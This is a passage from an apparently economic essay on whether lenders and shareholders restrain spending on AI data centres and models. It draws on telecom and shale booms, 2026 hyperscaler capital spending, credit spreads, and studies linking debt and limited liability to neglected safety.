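Executives justified the construction by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth in a year and about 25,000-fold in four. Two researchers at AT&T, one of them Odlyzko, estimated in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year, or growing 16-fold in four years. Lenders could have read their paper, but much of the best data belonged to WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks and whose executives were among those repeating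 the faster figure.

Loan terms also delayed lenders in learning that a borrower was failing. Many new telecoms companies sold discount notes, bonds that paid no cash interest for the first five years. This gave a company with hardly any customers time to build a network, but during those years it couldn't miss an interest payment, which was one of the few events that would have let bondholders intervene.

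Equipment makers lent to their own customers, and could profit from loans that a bank would refuse. Suppose a switch costs 60 to make and sells for 100, and the buyer borrows the whole price for a year at 10% interest. If the buyer will repay either the full 110 or nothing, a bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even. The manufacturer has spent only 60, so it needs a 55% chance. It can also report the sale immediately, while any loss comes later.

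Winstar, which was building a wireless network for businesses, overbuilt partly because it had a powerful and well-informed lender. That lender was Lucent, the largest American telecoms equipment maker, which had about $8 billion of customer loans, guarantees and lending commitments by 2000. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion. Winstar came to depend on this credit, and Lucent gained a great deal of control over it. According to the courts that later heard the case, Lucent used that control to make Winstar buy equipment long before it needed any, so that Lucent could meet its own sales targets. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million.

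Stock analysts might have warned investors, but many worked for banks that earned fees from telecoms companies. The best known, Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, wrote in a 2001 email published by American regulators that he had wanted to downgrade failing clients months earlier, but the firm's bankers had resisted. He later paid $15 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting wrongdoing.

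Banks that did notice a problem could protect themselves and still help the borrower raise money from others. In May 2001 WorldCom sold almost $12 billion of bonds, then the largest such sale by an American company. Investors who later sued presented evidence that several of the banks managing the sale had already lowered their internal ratings of WorldCom. The banks' monitoring did not stop the company from borrowing from other investors. Bond buyers who studied WorldCom's published accounts would have been misled, because the company was hiding costs through accounting fraud.

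Money for new networks became scarce after technology shares began to fall in March 2000. Companies that had planned to borrow again before their networks earned anything could not finish them or pay their debts. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12 billion. WorldCom followed that July with debts of about $41 billion.

### Shale drillers and their banks

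Output from a shale oil well falls rapidly after the first month, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production and often need new money. Many have a credit line whose limit depends on the value of their oil reserves. Banks review the reserves about every six months and can then reduce the limit.

Few lenders in other industries examine a borrower's projects so often, and the reviews seem to have improved some decisions. Rigsby (2020) found that companies with this kind of covenant produced more oil over five years than companies without it, and more quickly replaced the oil they extracted. Rigsby attributes this to the promise of a larger credit line, which encourages companies to drill high-quality wells. This supports the part of premise 3 about investing more carefully, but not the part about investing less, because a company that finds more oil can borrow more.

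The reviews also gave indebted companies a reason to start production at the wrong time. Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2017), in *Drilling and Debt*, studied 3,557 shale wells around the fall in oil prices in late 2014. By February 2015, oil for delivery in six months sold for 11% more than oil for immediate delivery. A company that had drilled a well but not yet fractured the rock could leave the oil underground at almost no cost and lock in the higher price. Waiting was worthwhile because a well's output is highest at the start.

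Most companies delayed by about a month compared with the year before, but the fifth of companies with the most debt did not. By going ahead, they gave up about 5% of a typical well's value, or $124,000. Across all the wells, this cost the average indebted company about 1.2% of the value of its shares.

The timing suggests that the banks' reviews caused the rush. Heavily indebted companies completed 22% of their waiting wells in the month before a review, compared with 9% in the month after. For other companies, the figures were 12% and 7%. Banks value a producing well more highly than an idle one, and a successful well also raises their valuation of undeveloped oil nearby. Gilje and colleagues estimate that finishing early increased the value of a company's collateral by 7% to 14%. A need for quick cash can't explain the rush, because completing a well cost about $3.5 million and brought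 in at most $350,000 a month.

Heavily indebted companies may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. But it compared wells within the same six-mile squares, so differences in the rock are unlikely to explain the result. The managers may have acted sensibly, since keeping a credit line may be worth more than $124,000 a well. Their lenders had made them invest sooner, at a cost to the project, to make the loan look safer.

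The consultancy Deloitte calculated in 2020 that American shale companies had run a combined cash deficit of $300 billion since 2010 and written off more than $450 billion of invested capital. Many went bankrupt when oil prices fell in 2015 and 2016, but the survivors sold new shares and went back to drilling.

Shareholders then began to demand restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported that a dozen large investors met in New York in September 2017 to discuss how to make shale companies put profits before growth. Over the next few years many companies tied executives' bonuses to returns instead of production, and promised to pay out more of their cash. In March 2022, after oil had risen above $100 a barrel, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked oil executives why listed producers were still limiting growth, and 59% named pressure from investors as the main reason. This is unusually direct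 evidence of investors' influence, although executives may prefer to blame investors for a decision they would have made anyway.

### What gave financiers control

None of these booms shows outside finance holding down total spending while investors were still optimistic. But famous busts are a biased sample, because a boom that lenders stopped early would attract less attention. In Britain's smaller railway boom of the 1830s, investors lost enthusiasm in time to prevent some of the building. A few years later, many people thought the boom had ended too soon, because the completed lines were successful. Odlyzko argues that this experience led investors to dismiss the warnings of the 1840s. Restraint can therefore be a mistake, and it may make investors less careful in the next boom.

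A financier's refusal mattered only when the company couldn't raise the money elsewhere. The institutions that rejected the Northern Pacific's bonds were right, but Cooke found other buyers. Morgan could demand voting power from bankrupt railways because few other banks could raise the money they needed. Financiers also had more influence when there were few of them, since one banker or a dozen large shareholders can settle on a demand far more easily than thousands of bondholders.

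Even then, how financiers used their power depended on how they expected to make money. Lucent wanted to sell equipment, so it pushed Winstar to spend. Morgan's bank needed investors to trust the next bond it sold, which gave it a reason to remove bad managers but no reason to oppose growth it thought would be profitable. Lucent's case is a warning about the circular financing of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the labs' suppliers have mostly bought shares instead of making loans, so they have more to gain than a lender would from the labs' long-run success.

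The shale producers of 2022 complicate the case against self-funding. High oil prices had given them enough cash to drill many more wells without raising money, which is when Jensen's theory predicts the most waste. After a decade of losses, their existing shareholders restrained them anyway. Shareholders in Alphabet and Meta would find it harder to restrain their companies, because the founders of both hold shares that give them far more votes than their stake would.

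## Have lenders and shareholders restrained AI spending?

Since 2025 the hyperscalers have had to raise part of their money from outside investors, which gives those investors a chance to restrain AI spending as shareholders restrained spending on shale. Whether they should depends on whether the companies are spending too much, and why. Having to persuade investors ought to help if managers are wasting spare cash, as Jensen feared, but it may help much less if each company is spending to stay ahead of the others.

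### A race for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models the AI boom as a contest among AI companies for a few dominant positions that will bring in most of the industry's revenue. A company improves its chances by investing more or earlier, but part of its gain comes from its rivals. Each company ignores its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend, so together they spend too much.

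A textbook contest, much simpler than Rungcharoenkitkul's model, shows how this happens. Two firms compete for a market worth 100, and each wins a share equal to its share of total investment. If both invest 10, each receives 50 and keeps 40. If one firm raised its investment to 20, it would receive about 67 and keep 47, while its rival would keep 23. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep raising their investment until each spends 25, when neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Each still receives 50 but keeps only 25.

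The market in this example is worth 100 however much the firms spend, so the extra investment achieves nothing for society. Real AI investment also creates useful services, and the efficient amount is well above zero. Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals, and compared the companies' investment with the amount the technology's returns to society would justify. Under conservative assumptions, the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount.

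The ratio rises to about three if demand is less elastic, meaning lower prices attract fewer extra customers. New capacity then adds less to the industry's total revenue, and more of the companies' spending goes into competing for customers who would have bought from one of them anyway.

If the lower ratio applied to the $720 billion to $740 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, about $240 billion of it would be excessive. That estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. If many AI companies can prosper, they have less reason to race. The model covers economic and financial losses. If faster AI investment also raised the risk of harm to third parties, the best level of investment for society would be even lower.

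Debt makes the race more dangerous in this model. Borrowing and circular financing let companies invest early to gain a head start, before they know what customers will pay. If revenue then disappoints, indebted companies may have to sell their AI hardware at the same time. Because the hardware is specialised, the natural buyers are other AI companies with the same problem, so prices collapse. The losses grow with debt, and one company's failure can spread to others through the investments and contracts that connect them.

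BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the model to compare two scenarios for AI spending between 2025 and 2030. In one, AI earns the revenue that companies expect. In the other, its productivity is half as high and investors withdraw some of their financing. The industry's surplus after investment and debt payments is smaller when companies have committed more, and in the second scenario it can become a loss.

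### Loyal managers can still overinvest

Jensen blamed overinvestment on managers who put growth ahead of shareholders' returns. In the two-firm contest, by contrast, managers act only in their shareholders' interests. A cautious manager who cut investment from 25 to 10 while the rival stayed at 25 would leave shareholders with about 19 instead of 25.

Lenders have no reason to object either, because a firm that borrows 25 and receives 50 can comfortably repay its loan. If the firm paid its cash out to shareholders, as Jensen recommended, it would just have to borrow, and lenders would be happy to provide the money.

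Lenders could still slow the race by raising the cost of capital for everyone. If both firms had to earn 1.20 for every 1 they invested, each would spend about 21. But if only one of them had to, the other would still spend almost 25 and win about 55% of the market. Expensive credit for Oracle or CoreWeave therefore doesn't necessarily restrain Microsoft, and may help it.

The supply of money matters more in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026), which compares training AI models to competition in education. If the rewards rise steeply enough with a model's skill, companies invest as much as they can. A company that had run out of its own cash could then invest only as much as financiers would provide, so even a modest reduction in lending would slow it.

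Companies can both race and waste cash, but the two explanations predict different reactions to a shortage of cash. If spare cash were the main cause of the spending, spending should have slowed as the cash ran out. Instead, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Three of the four had negative free cash flow in that quarter. This counts against the simplest version of Jensen's argument, but it doesn't rule out waste, because lenders may pay for bad projects too if they can rely on the companies' advertising or shopping income for repayment.

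### The case that demand justifies the spending

The companies say they are spending because customers want more computing than they can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Gerut reported that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled to $31 billion. Meta's case relies more on future improvements. It says its Muse models are very expensive to run, but expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

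Earnings have also grown almost as much as debt. Brill calculates that the hyperscalers' debts rose by $365 billion after the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation rose by $323 billion. Those earnings leave out the cost of replacing chips as they wear out or become obsolete, so they make a company that buys a lot of chips look more profitable than it is.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple test that includes this cost. AI investment pays for itself in a given year if

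*AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested.*

Suppose a company spends 100 on a data centre that lasts six years, costs 10 a year to run and has to earn 8% for its financiers. The company needs revenue of about 35 a year, or 38 if the equipment lasts only five years. If investors instead raise the cost of capital by half a percentage point, it needs only 0.5 more. A manager who is confident about demand and how long the chips will last has little reason to change plans over such a small rise.

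The same paper argues that some of the hyperscalers' spending is defensive. A cloud company that stops building may lose customers and partnerships with AI labs. Spending to keep them can still destroy value for shareholders if the new capacity earns a low return.

Some economists think companies invest too little in developing models. A better model takes business from rivals, which encourages too much investment, but it also creates value that nobody pays its developer for, which encourages too little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the business taken from rivals is only three-quarters as large as this unpaid value. That estimate assumes companies' strategies don't change and covers only model development, so it doesn't directly contradict Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate for the whole investment boom.

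Even a bubble might leave society better off. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which AI investment shifts income towards owners of capital, who save much of it. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes a larger stock of AI capital sustainable. Reaching that larger stock requires a period of excessive share prices, because accurate prices would not attract enough investment at the start. A lender who stopped such a boom would protect investors but could leave everyone else poorer.

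The hyperscalers could be overinvesting even though demand is strong today. A full data centre shows that customers want its computing at the current price, but they may not pay enough to cover the cost of all the data centres under construction. Some of those customers are AI labs spending their investors' money. The hyperscalers could also forecast total demand correctly and still overbuild, because each hopes to serve most of it.

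### What lenders charge

Investors who doubt a borrower can demand a higher credit spread, which is the interest they charge above a benchmark rate. At the start of 2026, they seemed to have few doubts about AI. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. The loans ran for about the same time, and lenders were about as likely to demand collateral (46% of AI loans, compared with 48% of others). The average AI loan was $169 million, nearly twice the average for other borrowers. After accounting for loan terms and borrowers' age and location, the spreads did not differ significantly.

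Aldasoro and colleagues note that share prices at the time implied exceptional profits from AI, while lenders were charging AI companies ordinary spreads. This could mean that lenders were underestimating the risk or that shareholders were overestimating the rewards. But an ordinary spread can be reasonable even for a company with exceptional prospects, because a lender gets the same repayment however well the company does.

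Buyers of highly rated bonds became warier during 2026.

| Measure | AI borrowers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on private credit loans, published January 2026 | 6.2 points | 6.1 points for other sectors |
| Spread on highly rated bonds, September 2026 | about 1.15 points | 0.78 points for the broader market |
| Rise in ten-year bond spreads, January to early November 2026 | about 0.50 points for hyperscalers | about 0.20 points for strong industrial companies |

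The private loans went to companies that a data provider classed under AI, big data or cloud technology, while the other rows cover much larger borrowers such as Alphabet. The private-loan figures also predate most of the 2026 borrowing. So the bond market's later caution doesn't show that private lenders changed their minds. In June, BIS still found that direct lending funds, which had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, offered them broadly the same pricing as other borrowers.

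The September figures come from KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a reprinted Reuters report. The portfolio managers it quotes disliked how much debt the hyperscalers were selling and how hard it was to predict when more would come, but they weren't worried about default. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory also complained that it was hard to see what return the spending would earn. The higher spread therefore partly reflects monitoring of AI projects, but mostly the extra yield investors require to hold more of the same few companies' debt.

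Borrowers also had to offer concessions, meaning higher yields on new bonds than on their existing ones. Alphabet offered a large concession in August. Russell Brownback of the investment firm BlackRock said that some companies with very high credit ratings were paying almost as much to borrow as companies near the bottom of the investment-grade range. Some investors were close to their limits on lending to any one company. They had begun to count the off-balance-sheet debts of separate data-centre entities as the technology company's own.

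A lender can also buy a credit default swap, which works like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. *AI债务融资激增*, from the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), reports that in late October the cost of this insurance rose sharply for Oracle, the chipmaker Broadcom and SpaceX, to levels more often seen for companies with poor credit ratings. Yet large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that same week.

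The total supply of debt may have been shrinking. Parekh (2026) reported in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that global AI debt sales fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. A few large deals can swing a monthly total, so this is weak evidence that borrowers couldn't find money. But Hoffman (2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders in October in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, and Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that financiers were openly doubting whether the spending could pay off.

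Early in November a fall in technology shares made more lenders wary. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks had become reluctant to finance deals even with guarantees from Anthropic or Google. Some lenders had already lent the industry as much as they wanted to. At JPMorgan Chase, the category of property loans that includes data centres had grown to $29 billion, or 12% of its commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier. A bank that wants to limit its exposure may refuse to finance a data centre even if the project is sound.

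All this is strong evidence that investors monitor the companies, at least how much they borrow. But the cost to the strongest borrowers was small. If Alphabet paid an extra 0.37 percentage points, the September gap, on all of the roughly $80 billion of bonds it sold in 2026, it would owe about $300 million more a year, less than 0.2% of its recent operating cash flow.

### What lenders ask for

Lenders can also ask for better terms. Brill reports that bond investors increasingly want faster repayment, completed projects instead of ones under construction, stronger lease protections and more secure collateral. Reuters reports that banks have been examining under what conditions a large technology company could reduce or end its commitment to a project. Some have also tested whether projects could still pay their debts in a recession. *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints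 bite* (Asthana, 2026) found that access to electricity, readiness for construction and the quality of tenants' commitments had become decisive for lenders in Asia.

Of the demands lenders make, faster repayment is the most likely to reduce later spending. A company that repays a $1 billion loan evenly over ten years pays $100 million of principal a year. If lenders require repayment in five years, it pays $200 million a year and has $100 million less each year for its next project. This resembles the restraint Jensen hoped for, although the company still gets the full $1 billion at the start.

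Lenders' preference for completed projects does less to restrain companies that can pay for construction themselves. A hyperscaler can build a data centre with its own cash and raise money against it afterwards, while a small developer without that cash may never start. Lease protections, such as Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, move risk without necessarily reducing it.

*US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms on American chip export rules to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain. Lenders can evidently set conditions on how a borrower handles AI chips, though these conditions concerned existing government rules.

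### Spending plans during 2026

Investors' warnings count as influence only if companies change their plans. Fitzgerald collected the 2026 capital expenditure forecasts that four of the hyperscalers gave during the year. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's own estimate.

| Forecast for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
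| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 130 to 145 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720 to 745 | 720 to 740 |

Planned spending rose by at least $80 billion between January and July. The small fall since July came mainly from Microsoft, which attributed its $5 billion reduction to other companies delivering capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion. These totals leave out much of the construction that other investors fund. Meta, for instance, is committed to only 20% of the $41 billion expected cost of its joint-venture data centres in Louisiana and Texas.

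Early statements about 2027 point to more spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. When asked about the cost of Amazon's plans, Jassy said the company could fund them.

This resembles Bliss and Flannery's result for American banks, and it has the same limitation. It doesn't show how much Amazon would have planned to spend if bond buyers had been more enthusiastic, which might have been $250 billion.

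The October forecasts also came too early to show any response to the market fall in November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in one day. The hyperscalers usually revise their forecasts when they report quarterly results, so their plans for early 2027 will be a better test. Even then, they may be slow to cut spending. Alphabet has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and a company with contracts like these can keep spending long after investors turn against it, as Britain's railways did after 1845.

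### Shareholders and founders' votes

Shareholders at first welcomed bigger AI budgets as a sign of ambition, according to Brill, but have become more worried about the effect on cash flow and debt. This worry is hard to measure from share prices because companies usually announce spending plans together with their results. For example, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on 29 October 2026. Investors had just learned about its negative free cash flow and its plans for 2027, but also about weak advertising revenue and losses on its investments. Any of these could have lowered the price. Amazon's shareholders were disappointed with its results too, despite Jassy's forecasts of rapid growth.

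A lower share price makes selling new shares less attractive and reduces the value of the shares that employees receive as pay, but it doesn't reduce the cash a company already has. Beyond their effect on the share price, shareholders' power depends mainly on their ability to replace the directors, which they lack at Meta and Alphabet.

Meta and Alphabet both have a class of shares with ten votes each, held mostly by their founders. The shares that the public can buy have one vote or, in the case of some Alphabet shares, none. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has roughly 60% of the votes, because his shares have ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in early 2025. Other shareholders can sell or complain, but they can't remove the board without the founders' support.

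In September 2025 Zuckerberg acknowledged on the technology podcast *Access* that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate. But he thought it riskier to build too slowly and miss out on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To a company in a race, falling behind seems worse than overspending. The comparison looks different to someone outside Meta, who would bear part of any harm from superintelligence but has no stake in Meta being the one to build it.

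Founders with voting control can still respond to shareholders. In October 2022 Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day, after it forecast heavy spending on data centres and virtual reality while its revenue was shrinking. By the following February it had announced 11,000 job cuts and lowered its forecast of 2023 capital expenditure from $34–39 billion to $30–33 billion. Meta credited a cheaper data-centre design for part of the saving, but the timing suggests that the share price also mattered, even though Zuckerberg's voting control allowed him to ignore it.

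Founder control does not explain most of the spending either. Amazon and Microsoft have no shares with extra votes, yet Amazon planned to spend more in 2026 than either Meta or Alphabet. Its shareholders could in principle have elected directors who opposed the plan. Many of them may have agreed with Jassy about demand, or wanted Amazon to keep competing in AI.

### Has scarcer money slowed AI?

If financiers were slowing AI indirectly, the first signs should appear among companies with weak credit. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, considered selling high-yield bonds in September 2026 and dropped the idea in October, Reuters reports. The same month, it arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured on its assets, to buy chips and develop data centres. Bond investors' caution changed who lent to Nebius and on what terms, but the company still got money to build.

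Other borrowers may have had more difficulty. Reuters found that companies were shelving some planned bond sales for data centres and chips, and that CoreWeave's bond prices had dropped sharply. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that people in the industry had begun to ask whether there was enough capital to pay for everyone's plans. Goldman Sachs nevertheless projects that hyperscalers will sell $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from about $250 billion in 2026. This projection assumes that investors will buy that much debt, which they may refuse to do.

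Financing problems at smaller companies could also delay the hyperscalers. Microsoft was waiting for capacity from other companies when it reduced its 2026 forecast, and some data-centre builders rely heavily on debt. But shortages of electricity, equipment or workers can equally cause late deliveries, and Microsoft did not blame financing.

By the end of October 2026, lenders and shareholders had not visibly slowed spending at the largest companies. Those companies were increasing their spending quickly and planned to spend more the next year. Financiers had probably delayed or cancelled some projects at weaker companies, though the public record doesn't show how much computing capacity was lost.

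The effect on frontier models was probably smaller still, because hyperscalers can move chips from customers to research. OpenAI and Anthropic are less able to do this. But if a small data-centre company fails, a better-funded competitor may buy its chips cheaply and use them to train models sooner than planned.

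## Why financiers may ignore harm to outsiders

If credit markets worsen, lenders and shareholders could still gain the power to slow the largest AI companies. Premise 4 concerns how they would use that power. A lender has a financial reason to prevent an accident only if the accident would make repayment less likely, and even then it can lose no more than it lent.

### The most a lender can lose

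Suppose a lender has lent 100, without collateral, to a firm with assets of 1,000. The firm has a 1% chance of causing an accident and having to pay for the harm. The accident would leave the firm's assets intact. If those assets don't cover everything the firm owes, the lender and the victims share them in proportion to their claims.

| Harm to outsiders | Expected harm | Lender recovers after an accident | Lender's expected loss |
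|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | about 20 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 500 | about 2 | 0.98 |

The lender's expected loss cannot exceed 1, because it can lose at most 100 and the chance of an accident is 1%. If the possible harm rises from 5,000 to 50,000, expected harm rises by 450, but the lender's expected loss rises by only 0.18. One extra percentage point of interest would cover the lender's expected loss in either case, so it has little reason to find out how large the possible harm is.

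Collateral can reduce a lender's expected loss to almost nothing. A lender that is owed 100 and has first claim on a building worth 300 gets its 100 back however many people are harmed. Applied Digital's bondholders have this kind of protection.

The lender also loses nothing if the firm is not liable. A court might decide that the criminal who used an AI model, rather than the model's developer, caused the harm. A company that only owns the building where the developer rents computers is even further removed from the harm.

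An accident could still hurt the lender if customers left or a government banned the product, because the firm might then earn too little to repay its debts. Lenders therefore have some reason to worry about AI accidents even where the law is unclear, but they can't lose more than they lent.

### Gambles at outsiders' expense

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard economic account of risk-shifting, in which shareholders gamble at their lenders' expense. It also explains that lenders who expect such gambles charge more from the start or insist on covenants, so the firm's owners bear much of the cost. People whom an accident might injure have no contract with the firm through which they could charge for the risk or limit it.

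Lenders may not object to a gamble that endangers outsiders. Suppose the firm in the example can release an AI model now and earn 50, with a 1% chance of doing 50,000 of harm. It could instead test the model for six months, remove the danger and earn only 20. Releasing the model now creates an expected harm to outsiders of 500, but it leaves the shareholders about 20 better off on average than testing would, even allowing for the chance that they lose everything. They could pay the lender 1 in extra interest to cover its expected loss and still be more than 19 ahead.

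Managers who plan to borrow again have a reason to treat lenders well. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) points out that Jensen and Meckling recognised that a manager known for exploiting investors will pay more for capital later, which increases the rewards of what they called "sainthood". AI companies return to the bond market often enough to care about such a reputation, but a company could keep its reputation for repaying investors while endangering everybody else.

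### When the harm exceeds a firm's assets

Shareholders' losses have a limit too. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied firms that cannot pay the full amount a court orders. In one example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company cannot lose more than $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the danger, or spend too little on safety.

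In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The best choice for society minimises

*cost of care + probability of an accident × harm.*

If the harm exceeds the firm's assets, a debt-free firm that is indifferent to risk instead minimises

*cost of care + probability of an accident × assets.*

A firm disregards any harm beyond the value of its assets, so firms with more assets take more care, and those with very few take none.

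Incentives also depend on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a debt-free firm with assets of 1,000 could do 5,000 of harm, and a precaution costing 8 would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%. The precaution would prevent 30 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm would not take it, because the firm can lose only its assets and so would save just 6. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, the firm would take it, because doing so would remove its entire expected liability of 10.

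A negligence rule works this well only if courts know what proper care is, which is hard to settle because frontier AI changes so fast. It also excuses a careful firm from paying for the accidents that still happen. A developer that followed accepted safety practice might therefore build more models, or more dangerous ones, than it would if it had to pay for all the harm they caused.

### What a rich company can lose in court

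Shavell's result supports a good argument for self-funding. For example, two firms might each have assets of 1,000 and a 1% chance of doing 5,000 of harm. One funded itself, so its shareholders stand to lose 1,000, an expected loss of 10. The other borrowed 900 and gave its lender first claim on its assets, so its shareholders stand to lose only 100, an expected loss of 1, and its lender would lose nothing.

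If an accident happened, the victims could collect 1,000 from the first firm and 100 from the second. A precaution that cost 5 and removed the danger would be worth buying for the first firm's shareholders but not for the second's.

On this reasoning, the public is safer if a dangerous model belongs to Alphabet than to a heavily indebted start-up. Alphabet's operations bring in about $180 billion a year, and a court could order it to use that money to pay victims. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders also have a lot to lose, because investors value the companies' shares highly, but an accident could wipe out much of that value and leave little for victims.

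The argument assumes that the rich company would be liable. But a company can put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, which may keep the parent's wealth out of victims' reach. Nobody is rich enough to pay for the worst cases, either. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage, a developer that could pay only $1 trillion would have reason to consider just a tenth of the damage when deciding what risks to take. Liability also does nothing to deter a catastrophe that would leave no courts to enforce it.

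### Injuries, recalls and toxic releases

Firms may also neglect safety because they are short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the accounts of American listed companies to injury records from a government survey of their workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt relative to its assets was one standard deviation higher, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the figure was 6.5%. Earlier debt predicted injuries but later debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

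Badly managed companies might both borrow more and injure more people, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to how well they were managed: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They compared workplaces whose owners gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose owners did not. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced the injury rate by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. A hidden difference between the workplaces could explain one of these results, but is unlikely to explain all three.

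An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it counted violations instead of injuries. A company can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

Lenders' control seems to make workplaces more dangerous, too. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) compared companies on either side of a covenant limit, using a sample of 2,049 American companies from 2000 to 2017. In the year after a breach, safety violations rose by 22% and the penalties for them by 83%. The increase was smaller where more workers belonged to unions.

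Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that companies cut jobs and safety spending to satisfy their lenders. However, their data come from government enforcement, and some inspections follow workers' complaints. If lay-offs led to more complaints, recorded violations could rise faster than injuries. The result is still a problem for premise 4, because it comes from firms whose lenders had just gained power over them.

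Customers seem to suffer as well. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to default, recalled products more often and for more serious faults. The study used two sudden falls in industries' cash flow to check that financial trouble was the likely cause. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls.

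Workers and customers deal with the company, so it pays for some of the harm it does them. Workers may demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, and customers may go elsewhere. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies whose injury rate was one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less. Companies short of money neglected safety even though this appears to have cost their shareholders money.

People who live near a polluting factory have less influence. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, used US government data on toxic releases from 1990 to 2014. They examined three changes that made it easier for companies to get money: the 2004 tax holiday, rising values of property that companies could use as collateral, and temporary rises in share prices that helped companies sell new stock. They report that these changes reduced toxic releases by 8% to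 18%, or about 14% on average.

Companies short of money shifted spending on pollution control to areas where the air failed national standards and penalties were heavier, and cut it elsewhere. Xu and Kim estimate that an average company in this position saved about $7 million a year, and that this cost the public about $428 million. A lender gains from the saving because it leaves more cash for repayment, but bears none of the larger cost unless a court or regulator passes it on.

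These studies mostly show the danger of running short of money, and borrowing can relieve a shortage. *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) found that companies cut toxic emissions after changes in state law made it easier for them to borrow. A hyperscaler that can sell bonds easily is not short of money, whether or not it spends its own cash. The weaker data-centre builders are most like the companies in the studies, and the AI labs would be too if investors lost interest.

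A shortage of money might make AI safer by keeping a developer from building a dangerous model at all. Injury rates would miss this effect. Cohn and Wardlaw measure injuries per hour worked, so a company that halved its operations would seem no safer even though it hurt half as many people. The pollution studies partly answer this objection because they measure total releases, and companies short of money released more, even if they also produced less.

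### Why indebted oil companies drilled safer wells

Debt can also make managers cautious. Gilje (2016) studied 184 American oil and gas companies and found that those in the most indebted quarter put a 21.6% smaller share of their investment into exploratory wells, which look for new fields. Exploratory wells failed 26.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for wells in known fields. If the indebted companies had been risk-shifting, or gambling with their lenders' money, they would have explored more, since a big discovery could rescue the shareholders.

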